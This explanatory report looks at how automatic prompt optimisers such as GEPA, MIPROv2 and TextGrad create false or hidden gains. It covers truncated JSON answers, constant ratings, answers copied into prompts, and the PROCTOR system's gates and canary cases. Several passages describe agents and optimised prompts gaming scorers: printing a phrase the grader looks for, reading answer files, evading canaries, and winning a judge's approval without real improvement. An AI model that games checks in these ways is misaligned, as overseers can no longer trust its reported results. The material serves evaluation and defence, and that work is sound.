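Outputs can change even when the prompt stays the same. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of repeated runs at temperature 0, the least random setting. Many of those differences wouldn't affect whether an answer passes a check, but some can. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran a judge with identical settings and got the same verdicts on 93% to 97% of items. To measure this variation, Han and Kim ran the initial prompt twice and counted how often the second run violated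 a requirement that the first had met. The rate was at most 0.7% for any requirement, so a much higher rate for an optimised prompt is unlikely to be noise of this kind.

### More right answers, fewer valid citations

The first results seemed to confirm the hypothesis. On HotpotQA, exact match rose 21 to 34 points, but the net regression on citations was 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. New violations exceeded the noise level for every requirement in all nine runs.

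The other two tasks showed little damage. On SQuAD, exact match rose from 35% to 72–78%, and the model became slightly better at declining unanswerable questions. On IFEval, the initial prompt already scored 90.8%, and the optimisers barely changed that.

All three optimisers met the preregistered criterion, but it was easy to meet. It required the lower end of a 95% interval to be above zero for at least one requirement. Han and Kim calculated the intervals by resampling the runs with replacement, and most comparisons had only three runs. With three runs, about 3.7% of resamples contain only the lowest run. A 95% interval normally cuts off the bottom 2.5%, so with the usual method its lower end is the lowest of the three runs. Such a comparison therefore meets the criterion whenever all three runs show some regression. On IFEval, some groups of instructions met it because a single test item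 had changed in all three runs. Han and Kim don't treat those cases as real regressions.

The HotpotQA losses were far too large to dismiss in this way. But violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause.

### The answers were cut off

Han and Kim then separated the outputs that contained a JSON object from those that didn't. The program found no object in 0.7% of HotpotQA outputs with the initial prompt and in 29.5% with the optimised prompts. Outputs without an object accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations.

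In the unreadable outputs, the model restated the question and reasoned through the paragraphs, but the text stopped before it reached the JSON. Every unreadable output in the question-answering experiments was exactly 200 tokens long, so the length cap almost certainly cut them off, although Han and Kim hadn't recorded why each response ended.

To check, they reran the initial prompt and the nine optimised HotpotQA prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else. All 4,500 responses ended normally and contained a readable object. The table gives averages over the three runs of each optimiser. Net regressions are in percentage points, and a negative number means more repairs than new violations.

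| Measure | Cap | Initial | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JSON object found | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net regression, citation | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression, abstention | 200 | | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
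| | 1,024 | | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net regression, length | 200 | | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| | 1,024 | | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

With the higher token limit, the losses almost disappeared and citations became slightly more reliable than with the initial prompt. MIPROv2 went from the lowest exact match of the three optimisers to the highest. Anyone who compared the optimisers only at 200 tokens would have ranked them wrongly for a system with a higher limit.

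None of this analysis was preregistered, so the explanation could be a false one found after seeing the results. That is less of a worry here because the rerun used the same prompts and questions and changed only the cap, and the extraction failures disappeared completely. The small differences that remain at 1,024 tokens are less certain, since Han and Kim didn't test them for significance.

### One question at both caps

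A question from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) shows how the cap produces these numbers. It asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and another says he was the former singer of Malfunkshun, so the answer is Malfunkshun. The responses below are invented.

With the initial prompt, the model answers immediately. It names the wrong band, Mother Love Bone, but cites both paragraphs by their correct titles. It also puts the JSON inside a code fence, the pair of markers that sets off code in formatted text. With the optimised prompt, it uses 210 tokens to work out who died and what he had done before, then writes a 35-token JSON object with the right answer.

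| Check | Initial prompt, either cap | Optimised prompt, 200 tokens | Optimised prompt, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Format | violated | violated | violated |
| Citation | met | violated | met |
| Length | met | violated | met |

The response is cut off at 200 tokens, during the reasoning. The program therefore records two new violations, one for citation and one for length, although the model never wrote a bad citation or a long answer. The cut-off response also violates the format rule, but this isn't a new violation because the initial response did too. Abstention doesn't apply because the question has an answer.

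When the 200-token cap cut off the optimised prompt's answer to a question that the initial prompt had already got wrong, exact match was 0 with both prompts, so the comparison showed no loss. This was probably common in the experiment, because the initial prompt got only 19.3% of the answerable questions right. The score counted the questions that the model got right because of the added reasoning, but most of the cut-off answers didn't reduce the measured gain.

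All the training and validation questions were answerable, so part of the problem also didn't show up when GEPA chose its prompts. In the tests with a 200-token cap, GEPA's prompts reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined from 89.3% to 32.7%. The published averages imply that the cap cut off more than half of the responses to unanswerable questions but only about a tenth of the others. The model may have kept searching for evidence that wasn't there, whereas long reasoning rarely reached the token limit on the questions used to choose the prompts.

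### The instruction was still in the prompt

A requirement can regress even when the optimiser keeps a key phrase from it. Han and Kim searched the optimised prompts for such a phrase from each requirement and found it in 61 of 63 cases, but 27 of those 61 still showed some regression. Other text in some of these prompts may have weakened or contradicted the requirement, which the search couldn't detect.

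That seems to have happened to the format rule. The prompts still included the instruction to return only a JSON object, but the model often wrote reasoning first. At 1,024 tokens, it did so in 25.7% of responses with TextGrad's prompts, 38.9% with GEPA's and 62.2% with MIPROv2's, compared with 2.7% with the initial prompt.

Han and Kim conclude that the optimised prompts are more accurate but break an explicit output contract. That is true, but the initial prompt broke it more often. It failed the strict format check on 90.4% of HotpotQA outputs, mostly because of the code fence. Whether optimisation made the format better or worse depends on the software that reads it:

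- A strict parser, which accepts only a bare object, could read 9.6% of outputs with the initial prompt. At 200 tokens, it could read 19.2% with GEPA's prompts, 32.7% with MIPROv2's and 63.6% with TextGrad's.
- A tolerant parser, which looks for an object anywhere in the text, could read 99.3% of outputs with the initial prompt. At 200 tokens, it could read between 53% and 86% with the optimised ones.
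- With 1,024 tokens, the tolerant parser could read everything.

The reasoning probably helped the model find the right answers, although Han and Kim didn't test it separately from the prompts' other changes. Other experiments suggest that requiring structured output immediately can lower accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o solved 56% of hard mathematics problems when it could reason freely and 40% when the prompt required an elaborate JSON format. When the interface forced GPT-4o mini to put its whole response into a function call, with no room for visible reasoning, its accuracy fell to 10%.

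Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found similar losses in six open models but little or none in most recent closed ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a closed model, so their results don't settle whether the JSON rule lowered its score. Testing the initial prompt with the larger cap and an added request for step-by-step reasoning would show how much of the gain came from reasoning alone. Some of the gain may also have come from shorter or more standard phrasing, since exact match counts a right answer as wrong if it is worded differently.

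### Rejecting prompts after the search

Han and Kim also tried two gates meant to protect the unscored requirements. They defined success as removing at least half of the new violations while lowering accuracy by no more than one point. Neither gate met this standard on the question-answering tasks.

After the ordinary search, the selection gate retested the top three candidates from each run on the validation questions, plus 50 unanswerable ones. A candidate passed only if its net regression was zero or lower on every unscored requirement. The gate chose the best candidate that passed, or the initial prompt if none did.

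On HotpotQA, the gate rejected all 21 optimised candidates and returned the initial prompt in all nine runs. New violations fell to the noise level, but the whole accuracy gain disappeared too. On SQuAD, the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was 50% to 61%, compared with 72% to 78% without the gate.

The gate correctly flagged the HotpotQA prompts as producing unusable answers under the 200-token cap. Raising the cap would have fixed this and kept the gain, but a gate that only counts violations can't show that.

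It was also too strict for the size of its test set. In three HotpotQA runs, the initial prompt was among the candidates and failed because one or two answers had changed since its previous evaluation. If a harmless prompt has an independent one-in-four chance of showing a small regression by luck on each of four requirements, it passes all four checks only 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% of the time. Setting the threshold slightly above the measured noise would avoid many of these false rejections, but would also let some small real losses through.

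### Penalising violations during the search

Han and Kim's in-loop gate gave a score of 0 to any output that violated a requirement and sent the proposer a description of the violation. They reran all 27 searches with this gate. The HotpotQA results at 200 tokens were as follows.

| Measure | Gate | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | without | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
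| | with | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |
| No JSON object found | without | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | with | 19.0% | 0.6% | 10.1% |
| Passed the strict format check | without | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
| | with | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

GEPA and TextGrad produced prompts that made outputs follow the format far more often, but exact-match accuracy fell by 6 and 14 points respectively. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, and most of these reductions fell short of the 50% needed to pass. One TextGrad run nearly passed. It removed more than 90% of new violations and raised accuracy by 1.7 points, but that estimate was too uncertain for Han and Kim to rule out a loss of slightly more than one point.

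Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens didn't recover the lost accuracy. The gated prompts reached 54.9% with GEPA and 42.8% with TextGrad, still 7 and 12 points below the ungated ones. With the gated prompts, the model also wrote its reasoning first less often, so the gate may have discouraged the behaviour that made the ungated prompts accurate.

MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. That prompt's outputs nearly always broke the format rule, so it scored about 5% on HotpotQA and 0 on SQuAD under the gate. A search gets little information when almost every output scores 0, but that can't be the full explanation, because the other two optimisers started from the same prompt. MIPROv2's proposer also received the descriptions of violations. Han and Kim didn't find out why none of its candidates replaced the initial prompt.

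Stripping the code fence before the format check would have given all three optimisers a fairer start. A softer score might also have helped. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had COPRO use the average success rate over 20 requirements as its score, so an output that failed one requirement still earned credit for those it met. On three writing tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the average success rate by 5.8 points over the original prompts. Ordinary COPRO, which used a judge's overall mark out of ten, gained about 2 points.

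Lee and colleagues suggest separating reasoning from formatting. The model can reason freely first and convert its answer to JSON in a second call, or use a built-in reasoning mode before it writes the JSON. In their experiments, this recovered most of the lost accuracy. The museum could keep its strict format this way, since the model would not have to reason and produce bare JSON in the same text.

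### How far the result extends

The study gives little support to the claim that optimisers generally make responses worse at meeting unscored requirements. Once the responses had enough room, they met the citation, abstention and length requirements about as well as before. But Han and Kim tested only one task model and didn't run their planned replication with an open model. Their searches were also short, with between one and ten distinct prompts per run, and a longer search might find prompts that do more damage. They estimate that their design could have missed a net regression smaller than about 15 points.

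Real losses of this kind can happen with other models. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules by hand to prompts for two small open models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, responses that passed the citation and content checks fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Other additions, which specified the output format, improved data extraction in both models. No optimiser was involved, and the 30 test cases are automatic variations on a smaller set, so they provide less evidence than 30 separate questions would. Still, a fall that large shows that general advice can make a model worse at meeting a requirement the advice never mentions.

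### Recording the output limit

A limit on output length can distort comparisons between prompts that produce responses of different lengths. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a set of school mathematics problems and varied only this limit. Accuracy was 51.6% at 256 tokens, where the limit cut off 59% of responses, and 92.0% at 512 tokens, where it cut off 3%. Verma recommends reporting the limit, the spread of response lengths, the share of responses that reach the limit and the rules that end a response.

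A limit on response length that suits one model may be too small for another. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave Qwen and DeepSeek models the same mathematics questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The limit left 49 of 450 Qwen responses without a final answer, but only 5 of 300 DeepSeek responses. Before anyone judges whether an answer is right, they record why the response ended, whether it contains an answer and whether the software can read that answer.

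The museum should do the same before it counts broken citations. If many responses have reached the cap, it should raise the cap and run both prompts again. Longer responses also mean higher bills and longer waits for visitors, so the museum should check how much the extra length adds to both. In Han and Kim's rerun, nine out of ten responses to the initial prompt were no longer than 85 tokens, while the equivalent figure for the optimised prompts ranged from 235 to 355.

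## Which fixed checks catch a false gain?

An invariant check tests a property that must always hold. For example, the museum's output must parse as JSON, and moving a catalogue entry from second place to fourth must not change which painting the model cites. A gate rejects any prompt that fails such a check, so a high score can't make up for the failure.

Each check covers only some failures. The table sorts ten of them by what they inspect.

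| Inspects | Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | no copied training text | memorised answers | a paraphrased answer |
| Prompt | required sections present | a deleted rating guide | a new line that contradicts the guide |
| Prompt | length limit | long lists of special cases | a one-line shortcut |
| Output | parses | prose instead of ratings | a wrong answer in the right format |
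| Output | not constant | the same rating for everything | ratings that vary at random |
| Output | defaults count as failures | software that fills in missing ratings | a model that writes the default itself |
| Behaviour | same answer after an irrelevant change | citing entry 1 every time | a constant answer |
| Behaviour | new answer after a relevant change | a constant answer | padding that pleases the judge |
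| Test environment | no access to answers | copying from old result files | answers the model learned in training |
| Test environment | canary cases | leaks nobody thought of | a cheat that skips the canary |

### Checking the prompt's text

A program can find copied text by comparing every run of ten words in the prompt with the training questions and answers, and by searching for names and identifiers that occur in only one training example. PROCTOR, the optimisation system that Wahi built in response to the failures in the field report, has a language model apply both rules. Ordinary string matching would take less compute and wouldn't miss an exact match.

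The measure of overlap has to suit the texts. *AutoVerifier* (2026), which describes a method for checking answers against references, audited the examples used to build that method for any that shared at least 90% of their tokens with an evaluation example. It found none when comparing whole examples, but 84 matches when comparing only the questions and reference answers. The paper attributes these matches to shared task wording. This measure works for two texts of similar length, but it would miss a 15-word answer copied into a 1,500-word prompt, because the answer is only about 1% of the prompt.

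A prompt can also contain details of the test. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a prompt that GEPA wrote for an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line computing tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, and its lessons included task names, exact file paths and fixes. One lesson listed phrases that the scoring program checks for, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL", which a statistics package prints when it runs. An agent could print that phrase without running the package. The lesson doesn't prove that any agent did so, but a search for task names would have flagged it for review.

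Some specific details belong in a prompt. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. A 12-month limit on contracts passes if it comes from company policy, but not if the proposer inferred it from three failed cases. The wording could be the same in both cases, so a program can only flag the number, and a person has to find out where it came from.

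In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tried to prevent copying during the search when they used GEPA to optimise a prompt for detecting fabricated references with Claude Haiku 4.5. The HALLMARK dataset contains genuine and fabricated bibliography entries for testing programs that detect such references. The proposer had to describe failures in general terms, and its instructions forbade copying author names, titles, citation keys or statistics about the data.

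Kim and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fabricated entries the model flagged and the share of genuine entries it passed. It rose from 70.0% to 80.0% on the validation set and from 70.2% to 76.1% on 831 held-out entries, so the held-out gain was more than half the validation gain. They don't report a search without the guard, so its contribution is unclear. The guard is only an instruction, which the proposer could ignore. Searching the finished prompt for titles and citation keys would turn it into a fixed check.

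A check for required sections should compare their content as well as their headings. The museum can mark the lines that the optimiser must not change and compare them character by character. It should also limit the length of both the whole prompt and each edit. In the later paper on reward hacking, Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block of text and that many small edits can add up.

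People can review a short prompt more thoroughly, which is a stronger reason for a length limit than speed. A shorter prompt may not make the agent faster. The optimised prompts that Lumer and colleagues tested were more than three times as long as the initial ones, but the agent averaged 139 seconds per query with them and 160 with the initial prompts. They timed only six queries, so the difference may be noise.

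### Checking the outputs

The museum should parse every output with the same software that will read it in use, since a more tolerant parser could hide failures. To detect constant answers, it can compare how often the most common output appears among the outputs and among the reference labels. It should also require the prompt to score higher than the best constant answer.

HALLMARK shows why the second step matters. In its development set, 54.2% of the entries are fabricated. A program that flagged every entry would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.542, so

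F1 = (2 × 0.542 × 1) / (0.542 + 1) ≈ 0.703

Qwen3-14B, a small model, flagged 98.5% of the entries and achieved an F1 score of 0.703. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.627, although it flagged 48% of the fabricated entries and 5% of the genuine ones. An optimiser that maximised F1 would therefore select the nearly constant answers.

Missing answers can also distort a score. When Kim and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, the service returned errors for 180 of the 831 held-out entries. The software recorded these as "uncertain" and left them out of the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine entries that the model flagged. The rate appeared to fall from 62.3% on the development set to 31.9%, which the researchers attribute to the missing entries. The museum can count every missing or filled-in answer as a failure and report the number separately. If there are many, it should check for an outage before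 blaming the prompt.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

The museum can test behaviour with pairs of inputs. In one kind of pair, it changes something irrelevant by paraphrasing the visitor's question or shuffling the five catalogue entries. The answer and the cited painting should stay the same. In the other kind, it changes the relevant fact, for instance by editing a painting's date from 1642 to 1651, and the answer should change to match. It can then calculate two rates:

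stability = pairs with the same answer / pairs with an irrelevant change

sensitivity = pairs with the correct new answer / pairs with a relevant change

A model that always gives the same answer has perfect stability and no sensitivity, so the museum needs both rates. Shuffling the entries would expose a prompt that made the model always cite entry 1, because the model would still cite entry 1 after the supporting entry had moved. In the sycophancy experiment by Biddulph and Carroll, pairs that differed only in the notes about the user's trust in AI would have exposed the exploit.

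Stability tests don't need reference answers, so the museum can use real visitors' questions. Some answers change even when the input doesn't, so the museum should also repeat the original questions unchanged and compare how often the answers change in each case. Neither kind of pair would detect a prompt that padded every answer with phrases that raise the judge's scores.

HALLMARK includes something close to a sensitivity test. Kim and colleagues made some of its fabricated entries by giving genuine references another paper's authors. A good detector should flag these entries much more often than genuine ones.

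| Model | Flagged with swapped authors | Flagged when genuine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 flags most of the swapped entries, but it flags nearly as many genuine ones, so the wrong authors had little or no effect on its verdict. The small gaps for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek could be chance, because the two columns use different papers and there were at most 76 swapped entries. All three models used the same handwritten prompt, so these figures illustrate the test but don't show how optimised prompts would do on it.

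Changing the instructions can also have a large effect. Kim and colleagues tried four handwritten versions of their prompt on 150 entries. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate ranged from 21% to 58%, and across four models, 17.4% of verdicts differed from those with the standard version. One version encouraged the model to say when it was uncertain, so these weren't pure paraphrases. Still, GPT-5.1's 37-point range is wider than the 24-point fall in false alarms that GEPA achieved for Claude Haiku 4.5. It is therefore useful to compare an optimised prompt with a few handwritten alternatives, since one of them might do as well without a search.

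### Keeping the answers out of reach

The museum should delete old result files before a test and give the model only the tools it needs. It should also check the questions for clues to the answers. HALLMARK hides the web-address field so that a detector can't check whether a link works. Kim and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on features such as year, title length and number of authors. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 54.2% for always giving the more common label, so these features alone revealed little about the label.

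Canary cases can reveal leaks that these precautions miss. In Wahi's version, a canary is a question with a stored answer that no honest analysis would produce. The museum could ask what a picture frame is made of and store "walrus tusk" as the answer, even though the catalogue says oak. If the model answers "walrus tusk", it has probably found the answer file.

Wahi treats a passed canary as a warning rather than proof of cheating, because a badly written question or a scoring bug can also cause a pass. The later paper also advises keeping canaries out of the main score, since a prompt would otherwise earn extra points for cheating.

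One canary is enough to detect an agent that copies every answer, but not one that copies only some. If an agent copies a random share s of its answers, the chance that at least one of k canaries catches it is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If an agent copies 20% of its answers, one canary has a 20% chance of catching it and ten have an 89% chance, but an agent that recognises the canaries can avoid them all.

### PROCTOR's five layers

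PROCTOR combines several of these checks. A coordinating agent runs the tests and changes the prompt. Separate language-model calls diagnose failures, draft edits and review them, and Wahi calls the reviewer the Teacher. The system has five layers of protection:

1. The agent being tested runs in a closed workspace without file tools or earlier results.
2. The models that diagnose, draft and review can't open files, run tests or change the prompt, and they start each round with no memory of earlier ones.
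3. Mechanical checks reject an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (five in an approved restructuring), tells the model to use outside tools, or breaks the prompt's declared output format.
4. The coordinator sets aside held-out cases at the start. The other models never receive them, and the coordinator reads only the overall pass rate.
5. Canary cases trigger an investigation if an agent passes them.

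The mechanical checks run before the Teacher reads an edit. If M is their verdict and T is the Teacher's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the coordinator applies the edit only if

M × T = 1

The Teacher can reject an edit that passed the mechanical checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. After applying an edit, the coordinator reruns the training cases and keeps the edit only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

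Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals in about fifty rounds.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many added examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rating guide | 1 |
| Agent passed a canary case | 1 |

Few of these were false gains. The six reversals removed edits that lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, whereas a false gain raises it. The two rejections for added examples seem to have come from mismatched rules, since the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples and the gate allowed one. The other five rejections may have stopped a false gain, though it is unclear whether a gate or a person caught the placeholder. The counts don't show how many false gains got through or how many useful edits the gates rejected.

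Wahi acknowledges that several problems remain unsolved. The Teacher approved all six edits that later lowered the pass rate. It is a language-model judge, and it reads text that another model wrote to get its approval. After a rejection, the drafting model can try again up to three times with a record of the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to get edits approved without improving them. The check for tool instructions recognises only the phrases on its list. Most held-out sets have four to eight cases, enough to detect only a very large loss. There is also no mechanical remedy for a judge that ranks trivial errors above serious ones.

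### Which checks would have stopped the constant rating?

The table applies the checks to the field report's placeholder prompt, whose unreadable output the software turned into a rating of 3 for everything.

| Check | Would it have stopped the prompt? |
|---|---|
| No copied training text | no |
| Required sections | only by comparing the guide's content, because the placeholder contained the words "Core Rubrics" |
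| Length limit | no, because the prompt became shorter |
| Limit on edits | no, because replacing the whole guide can count as one edit |
| Output parses | yes |
| Output not constant | yes |
| Defaults count as failures | yes |
| Irrelevant changes | no, because every rating stayed at 3 |
| Relevant changes | yes, for the same reason |
| No access to answers | no |
| Canary cases | no, unless a canary's stored rating was 3 |

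The parser check is the simplest. Counting defaults as failures would also have corrected the score. If each missing rating counted as an error of 4 points, the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 5, the prompt's error would have been 4.

The prompt would have been harder to catch if it had told the model to write 3 every time, because the output would have parsed and the software would have had no defaults to fill in. The checks for constant output and relevant changes would still have caught it. If the model had varied its ratings at random, only the check for relevant changes would have caught the prompt reliably.

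Requiring the judge to beat the best constant prediction would also have rejected the original prompt, because its error of 0.96 was worse than the constant's 0.92. The checks are therefore worth running on the initial prompt before starting a search.

### Is it enough to read the prompt?

Reading the optimised prompt is a good way to catch problems that it states openly. In Biddulph and Carroll's study, most prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. Anyone who read the prompts from Lumer and colleagues' first search would have found the answer key.

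It works less well for predicting what a model will do with the instructions. The prompts Han and Kim studied still contained the format rule that the model often broke, so a reviewer who searched for the rule might have approved them.

In another example, from Wahi's field report, four cases timed out because the prompt ordered agents to read a file they could no longer open. The optimiser added a line below that order telling agents not to use file tools when none were available, but two cases still timed out. All four passed after a rewrite moved the line to the top of the section and stated that it took priority. Four cases are very few, and the rewrite changed both the line's position and its wording. Even so, a reader could easily have thought the two versions were equivalent.

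The museum should therefore read the winning prompt for copied facts, strange instructions and missing rules, and test the outputs to see what the prompt does.

### What does a strict gate cost?

The text checks need hardly any computing. In one PROCTOR run, diagnosing failures and drafting and reviewing edits used about 15,000 tokens, while testing used about 45 million. The larger drawback is that a strict gate can reject a useful prompt. Han and Kim's selection gate, for example, eliminated the whole accuracy gain on HotpotQA.

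Sometimes the gate requires more evidence than the museum has. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, optimised prompts for models that block attacks on other AI systems. They limited the share of attacks the model could miss and, within that limit, maximised the share of harmless inputs it let through. Their first method, CPS, uses GEPA to write 20 prompts from training data, then tests them on separate examples. It accepts a prompt only if a cautious upper estimate of its missed-attack rate is within the limit.

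For a prompt that misses none of m test attacks, that estimate is

upper limit = 1 − β^(1/m)

Here β is the allowed chance of error for each prompt. Jawad and colleagues set the overall chance at 10%, so with 20 prompts β is 0.10/20 = 0.005. To show that the true rate is at most 10%, a prompt must stop 51 out of 51 attacks. If it misses one, the test needs 72 attacks. With one candidate prompt, 22 out of 22 would be enough. The museum could use the same calculation to limit unsupported citations, but a curator would have to check the citations.

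CPS found an acceptable prompt in 8 of 12 settings. The second method, CRISP, uses the check results to guide further rewriting and found one in all 12. The table shows the share of harmless inputs that each method's prompt let through when GPT-4o mini screened text for hidden malicious instructions.

| Allowed missed attacks | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 58% |
| 20% | 86% | 86% |
| 30% | 88% | 86% |

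At the strictest limit, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless inputs. CPS found a much better prompt under the same limit, so these false blocks came largely from CRISP's search rather than the limit. In some other settings, however, the strictest limit ruled out every CPS prompt.

All accepted prompts stayed within their limits on a separate test set. The guarantee depends on future attacks resembling the test attacks, and it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying different attacks until one succeeds.

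### Which checks should stay outside the search?

An optimiser that receives a check's result can learn to pass the check. This does little harm when passing the check is the same as meeting the requirement. If the museum penalises outputs that don't parse and the proposer finds a way to make them parse, the museum has what it wanted. The same is true of a limit on prompt length.

Other checks test only a sample of the cases a requirement covers, or detect only one symptom of a violation. A proposer given the ten-word rule can evade it by paraphrasing a training answer, and one shown the canaries can tell the model to avoid them. If it is shown the pairs of changed inputs, it can write rules for those particular changes. These checks should stay outside the search, with their examples and detailed results hidden from the proposer.

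Even harmless feedback may not help on new questions. In an exploratory test on legal questions, Mitra and Mahmud told the proposer which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. About 40% fewer results changed on the training questions and the net gains were similar, but test accuracy didn't improve.

CRISP limits how much information the search gets from the separate attack examples. It first estimates a prompt's missed-attack rate from the training data, then checks the estimate against the separate examples. If they support the estimate, the search receives only that confirmation. If they don't, it receives a rounded figure, and the failure uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out. CRISP doesn't use the separate harmless examples until it makes its final choice of prompt.

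More simply, the museum can run the parser, required-section and length checks on every candidate, and save the canaries and changed inputs for the winner. If the winner fails, the museum can fix the cause and search again, but it should write new canaries and changed inputs before testing the next winner.
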